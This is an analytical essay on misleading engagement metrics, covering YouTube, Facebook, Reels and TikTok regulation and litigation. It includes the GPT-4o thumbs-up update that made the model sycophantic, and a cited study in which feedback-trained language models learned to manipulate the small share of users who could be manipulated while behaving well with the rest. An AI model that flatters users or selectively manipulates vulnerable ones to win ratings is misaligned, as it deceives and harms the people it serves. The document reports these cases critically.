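These case histories are a biased sample. A bad measure becomes public when a company is proud of having replaced it, or when somebody leaks documents or goes to court. Outsiders don't hear about measures that a company fixed quietly or that still mislead it. The case histories also lack a control group. YouTube stopped ranking videos by views in 2012, for example, but comparing the years before and after mixes the effect of that change with everything else that happened to online video. The accounts do describe which errors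 went unnoticed, what exposed them and how long the repair took.

### YouTube: from views to watch time

When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team put video views above everything else. It trained the recommender to maximise clicks, and views rose sharply. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) gives Goodrow's example of what went wrong. Someone searches for footage of a recent fight, and YouTube recommends a video whose thumbnail shows a spectacular punch, but the video is of a man in his living room talking about the punch. The viewer leaves and tries another video, and each attempt counts as a view.

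Suppose one page of recommendations leads a viewer to open three misleading videos for 15 seconds each before giving up, and another leads the viewer straight to a real four-minute clip, which they watch in full. The first page scores three times as high on views, but the second scores more than five times as high on time watched. As with the free-phone ad, a model can forecast the clicks accurately, so there is no forecasting error for refitting to correct. Goodrow's team found the problem by studying what people did after they clicked and seeing them hop from video to video.

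On 15 March 2012, about a year after Goodrow took over, YouTube began ranking videos by watch time. Daily views fell about 20% in one day. A company that judged this change by an A/B test on views would have rejected it. Goodrow alternated between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting the site as before and that watch time was rising. By May, average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier.

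A lot can change in a year, so that last comparison is weak evidence. In a post explaining the decision to creators, YouTube reported that total watch time rose immediately, which is harder to attribute to other causes.

The change hurt some creators. According to Business Insider, several called Goodrow to say the site must be broken, and one, who had quit a job to make misleading videos, feared being unable to pay the mortgage. People who profit from a bad proxy can sometimes keep it in place, but these creators had little power over YouTube. The company also stood to gain more from this change than companies do from most corrections, because longer viewing leaves more room for ads.

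Creators also tried to adapt to the new measure. Some shortened their videos, hoping viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this could backfire, because the software rewarded a video for its contribution to the whole viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next.

The same post treated longer watch time as a sign that viewers were happier with what they had found. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a session can get longer while its value to the viewer falls. Judged by watch time, someone who meant to watch one clip and is still watching at 2 a.m. counts as a great success.

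### From watch time to satisfaction

Critics inside and outside YouTube complained that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, as Bergen and Shaw reported in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (2019). In 2016, four years after the move to watch time, YouTube changed its recommender to account for viewer satisfaction, which it estimated from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

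The trouble continued, and in March 2017 advertisers began to boycott YouTube, which removed ads from videos it considered questionable. By 2019, YouTube had introduced two more internal measures. One was the total time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments, and the other was "quality watch time", which was meant to identify videos that did something better than keep people on their phones. The advertisers were well placed to force a change because they could see what was wrong and take their money elsewhere, while viewers drawn into hours of bad videos may not have known there was a problem.

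Surveys and likes are also incomplete measures, because they come mostly from people who chose to watch. Bergen and Shaw give the example of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five most recent videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Nothing suggests that these viewers were lying, but their ratings don't measure any effect the videos had on other people.

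People can also sabotage ratings. In December 2018, many people clicked "dislike" on YouTube's own review of the year to protest against the company's policies for creators, so those dislikes measured anger at YouTube as well as opinions of the video.

In April 2019 YouTube had still not settled how its new measure of quality would work. It declined to comment on the new metrics and did not disclose whether it had stopped using watch time. The company was hiring people to rate videos and train its software. At the time, software could find every video about the moon landing but had trouble identifying the ones that denied it happened. That task has since become easier, and the studies of values on X used language models to label posts in much subtler ways. But deciding what counts as quality, and so what to reward, is as hard as it was.

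### Facebook: points for comments and anger

Facebook announced its best-known change of measure in January 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over videos and news that people took in passively. Measuring time spent had not distinguished between these two uses of the feed. Facebook cited research linking passive scrolling to lower well-being, and people were commenting and posting less, according to its own figures.

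In 2021, The Wall Street Journal published the weights Facebook gave to different responses to a post, using internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment or reshare earned 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. Ignoring those adjustments, a photo of a new baby with 100 likes and two long comments would earn 160 points. A post attacking a politician with 20 likes, 10 angry-face reactions and 10 long comments from people arguing about it would earn 20 + 50 + 300 = 370.

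The points measured how much people interacted but not whether they were glad to. According to the Journal, staff warned that misinformation and toxic or violent posts were unusually common among reshares, and that political parties in Europe had complained of being pushed towards attacks because attacks now did better. A BBC investigation published in March 2026 and reproduced by MyJoyOnline quotes another internal study, which found that posts touching on people's moral beliefs drew far more engagement, especially when they caused outrage. The ranking counted this engagement as a sign that people liked such posts and wanted more.

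Facebook corrected its ranking one part at a time. By 2020, it had stopped using the likelihood of long reshare chains to boost political and health posts. The Washington Post later reported that Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero in September of that year, two years and eight months after Zuckerberg's announcement. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active on the site as before. If that is right, Facebook could have made this change in 2018 with almost no loss of engagement. The company denied that its ranking was the source of political division, which it said had been growing for decades.

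X has since come to a similar conclusion about replies, another heavily weighted action that people perform for opposite reasons.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

AI assistants also learn from their users' reactions. OpenAI's ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers, and in April 2025 the company used these ratings in an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

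OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals have different weights, like the predicted likes and replies in a feed. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

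An invented example shows how separate tests can miss this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, and each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 0.2 higher. If the company adds one new signal with 15% of the total weight, the honest answer still scores higher overall, because 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085 is more than 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. A team that tested each signal alone would therefore approve all three. But if the company adds all three, each with 15% of the weight, the main signal keeps only 55%. The flattering answer then scores higher overall, because it gains 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 and loses only 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055.

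The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and in an A/B test, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they mostly worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update.

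The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from early usage and other signals, including user feedback. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User feedback both hid the fault and helped to expose it, possibly because people rate one answer at a time. A user enjoys a compliment on one business plan, and realises that the assistant praises everything only after it compliments a few worse ones. The size of the fault must have helped too. If the new model had been only slightly more flattering than the old one, users would have had less to complain about and the good test results would have stood. The company could also go back to an older version that worked, which is much harder for a society that has got used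 to a feed over ten years.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for flattery before each launch and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned an extra trial phase with volunteers.

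These remedies address the fault OpenAI already knows about. A test for flattery won't detect the next unexpected behavior, and OpenAI warns that its evaluations won't catch everything. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a quick thumbs-up, but it has the latency problem described earlier. Users who have come to depend on an assistant's approval may also keep reporting satisfaction for months.

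Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users could be manipulated, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Real users may behave differently from simulated ones, but an A/B test that compared average ratings would be a poor way to check whether the same thing happens to them.

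### Reels and the cost of correction

OpenAI could undo its mistake in a few days. Former employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describe a harm that staff knew about but the company was reluctant to fix because doing so threatened engagement.

Instagram launched its short-video feed, Reels, in 2020 to compete with TikTok. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, told the BBC that Reels had started without sufficient safeguards, and handed over dozens of internal documents. According to one of them, reported by MyJoyOnline, bullying and harassment was 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than in comments on posts in the main Instagram feed. Reels comments also had 19% more hate speech and 7% more violence and incitement.

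The figures are relative, so if four in every 1,000 comments on ordinary posts were bullying, a 75% higher rate would mean seven in every 1,000 on Reels. The figures also don't isolate the effect of the ranking, since short videos may attract different commenters. They were still a clear enough warning that Reels had a worse problem than the rest of Instagram.

According to Motyl, safety staff needed approval from the teams that ran Reels before they could introduce a protective feature, and those teams had a reason to refuse because toxic posts draw more engagement. Other former employees said Meta assigned 700 people to expanding Reels while refusing requests for two child-protection specialists and ten people for election safety. An engineer whom the BBC calls Tim had worked on reducing "borderline" content, meaning harmful but legal posts such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. He said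 a senior vice-president decided to stop limiting such posts when people were engaging with them, because the company was losing to TikTok and its share price was down.

Clarke lists this kind of competitive pressure among the reasons people keep a proxy they know is bad. Tim recalled colleagues looking for anything that would add 2% or 3% to the next quarter's revenue. If a safety measure cuts engagement by 1%, the loss shows up in that revenue immediately, but the benefits may never show up there.

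Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommender from 2020 to 2024, described another way harm could go unexamined. The engineers who built the ranking saw each video only as an ID number. They relied on separate safety teams to remove harmful videos, much as a car's engine designers rely on others to design the brakes. TikTok was adjusting its algorithm almost weekly, and Ding began to see more borderline posts, which appeared only after a user had browsed for some time. An audit that copied only the top of a feed, as the Twitter audit did, could miss these posts.

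These are all allegations, supported by documents that the whistleblowers selected. Meta told the BBC that it does not deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain, and pointed to its investments in safety and its protected accounts for teenagers. TikTok called the claims against it fabricated.

Meta's denial is mainly about intent, but Motyl's account could be true even if nobody wanted harm. It requires only that the ranking rewards engagement and that managers who are judged by engagement can veto changes to the ranking.

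### From a verdict to a settlement

Courts and regulators can press a company to change when its own staff can't, but not every step in a case carries the same weight. A lawsuit begins with allegations, and a settlement ends the dispute without deciding whether they were true. A preliminary finding is a regulator's provisional view. A verdict follows a trial in which both sides could contest the evidence.

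| Case | What has been decided | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Google | In March 2026, a jury found both companies negligent | The judge refused a new trial in June; Meta is appealing and Google has said it will |
| Later Los Angeles test cases | Nothing | The plaintiffs settled or dropped their claims |
| 52 attorneys general against Meta | Nothing; Meta admitted no wrongdoing | The parties settled in August 2026 |
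| European Commission and TikTok | Preliminary findings in February, July and November 2026 | TikTok can reply; there is no final decision |

The plaintiff in the first Los Angeles trial was a young woman who said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram at an early age. The jury awarded her $6 million. DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* puts Meta's share at $4.2 million and that of Google, YouTube's owner, at $1.8 million.

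Much of the argument was about whether the case concerned design or content. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that the companies claimed this protection and that Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the claim because the law does not cover their design choices. The court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* lists endless scrolling, notifications and recommendations among the features at issue. Kuhl found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content she saw.

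Meta expects to win on appeal and says the claims are an attempt to get around Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech. The companies have also argued that many things besides design affect how people behave online and that they already offer parental controls and screen-time tools.

The jury decided what had happened to one person, whereas an experiment measures how much a design changes people's lives on average. Nobody can observe how the same girl would have grown up without Instagram. The jurors had to leave content aside, so the verdict has little bearing on whether ranking by engagement selects worse videos.

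More than 3,300 similar cases were pending in California's state courts in June, and at $6 million each they would cost the companies about $20 billion. Actual awards would vary widely, and some plaintiffs would lose, but the sum helps explain why the companies have avoided a second verdict. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) describes how the next cases ended. Snap (the maker of Snapchat), TikTok and YouTube settled one due for trial in August, and the plaintiff then withdrew the claims against Meta. Snap was the last company to settle another, two days before opening statements in November. The first school district chosen for a trial has also settled with all the companies, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

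Settlements save legal costs and spare executives from testifying. They also keep internal documents out of court, which makes it harder to find out what the companies' own research showed.

The largest settlement ended a federal trial in Oakland, California, less than ten days after it began. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts its value at up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on Meta's rivals accepting similar terms. News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026), citing BBC News, reports that the judge has since approved the agreement.

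Teenagers will get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and the apps will lock them out between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent changes the setting. They will see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and will be able to turn off autoplay and switch to a feed without personalised ranking. Most of the terms last ten years, but the time limit and the night lock last five unless other platforms adopt them.

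The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Meta's $18 billion settlement* (2026), points out that the default feed is unchanged. The software will therefore go on learning to hold teenagers' attention, though they will have fewer hours a day to use the app. The shorter hours may still do a lot of good, because a locked app, unlike the Chinese platform's sleep reminders, leaves the software with no activity to learn from at 3 a.m.

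Under the agreement, an independent auditor will check whether the safety features work. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, argues that the settlement should be judged by whether the harms fall. That will be difficult to establish because nearly every state is taking part. If teenagers sleep better in 2028, the auditor will have few similar teenagers without the limits to compare them with. Meta could make the comparison much easier by introducing the features at randomly chosen times in different places.

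### The European Commission and TikTok

The European case deals more directly with the ranking formula. The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take effective steps to reduce them. The Commission therefore has to decide whether TikTok did enough to address a risk, and does not have to prove that the feed made a particular person ill.

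The European Commission published its first preliminary findings on TikTok's design in February 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender as addictive features. It faults TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission sees a possible warning of compulsive use in the kind of usage figure that Bing took as a sign of success.

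The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok already had time-management tools, but the Commission considered them too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*.

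In July, the European Commission issued preliminary findings on the protection of minors, and in November it turned to the "For You" feed. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more someone interacts with a kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) that European officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The investigators also found that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments but had not analysed them properly.

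TikTok has a "not interested" button, which should let users escape recommendations they don't want. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations* reports the Commission's preliminary view that the button does too little, because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over users' stated wish to see less of something. If a girl presses the button on one weight-loss video and then watches the next five to the end, a system that relies mostly on viewing time gets five signals to show her more and one to stop. Her viewing record doesn't show whether she wanted more.

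The Commission suggests, among other changes, that TikTok give more weight to explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations. YouTube adopted that signal in 2012 to address the problem of misleading clicks. Without it, a feed would have to rely much more on deliberate actions such as likes, shares and "not interested". These probably reflect people's values better, as reposts did on X, but they are scarce, so the feed would learn more slowly and people might see more videos that bore them. The Commission also wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly, which could show how large these effects are.

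Amnesty International's research supports part of the Commission's account. Lisa Dittmer reports in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026) that in some cases a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. This is good evidence of how fast the feed responds, but much weaker evidence that the videos cause depression, because teenagers who are already unhappy may look for sad videos.

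Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see. The company now has to respond formally. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Dittmer welcomes the case but complains that enforcement is slow, because the law leaves regulators to prove a breach without first setting clear design standards. The Commission's findings on infinite scroll and autoplay were still preliminary in mid-November, nine months after it published them.
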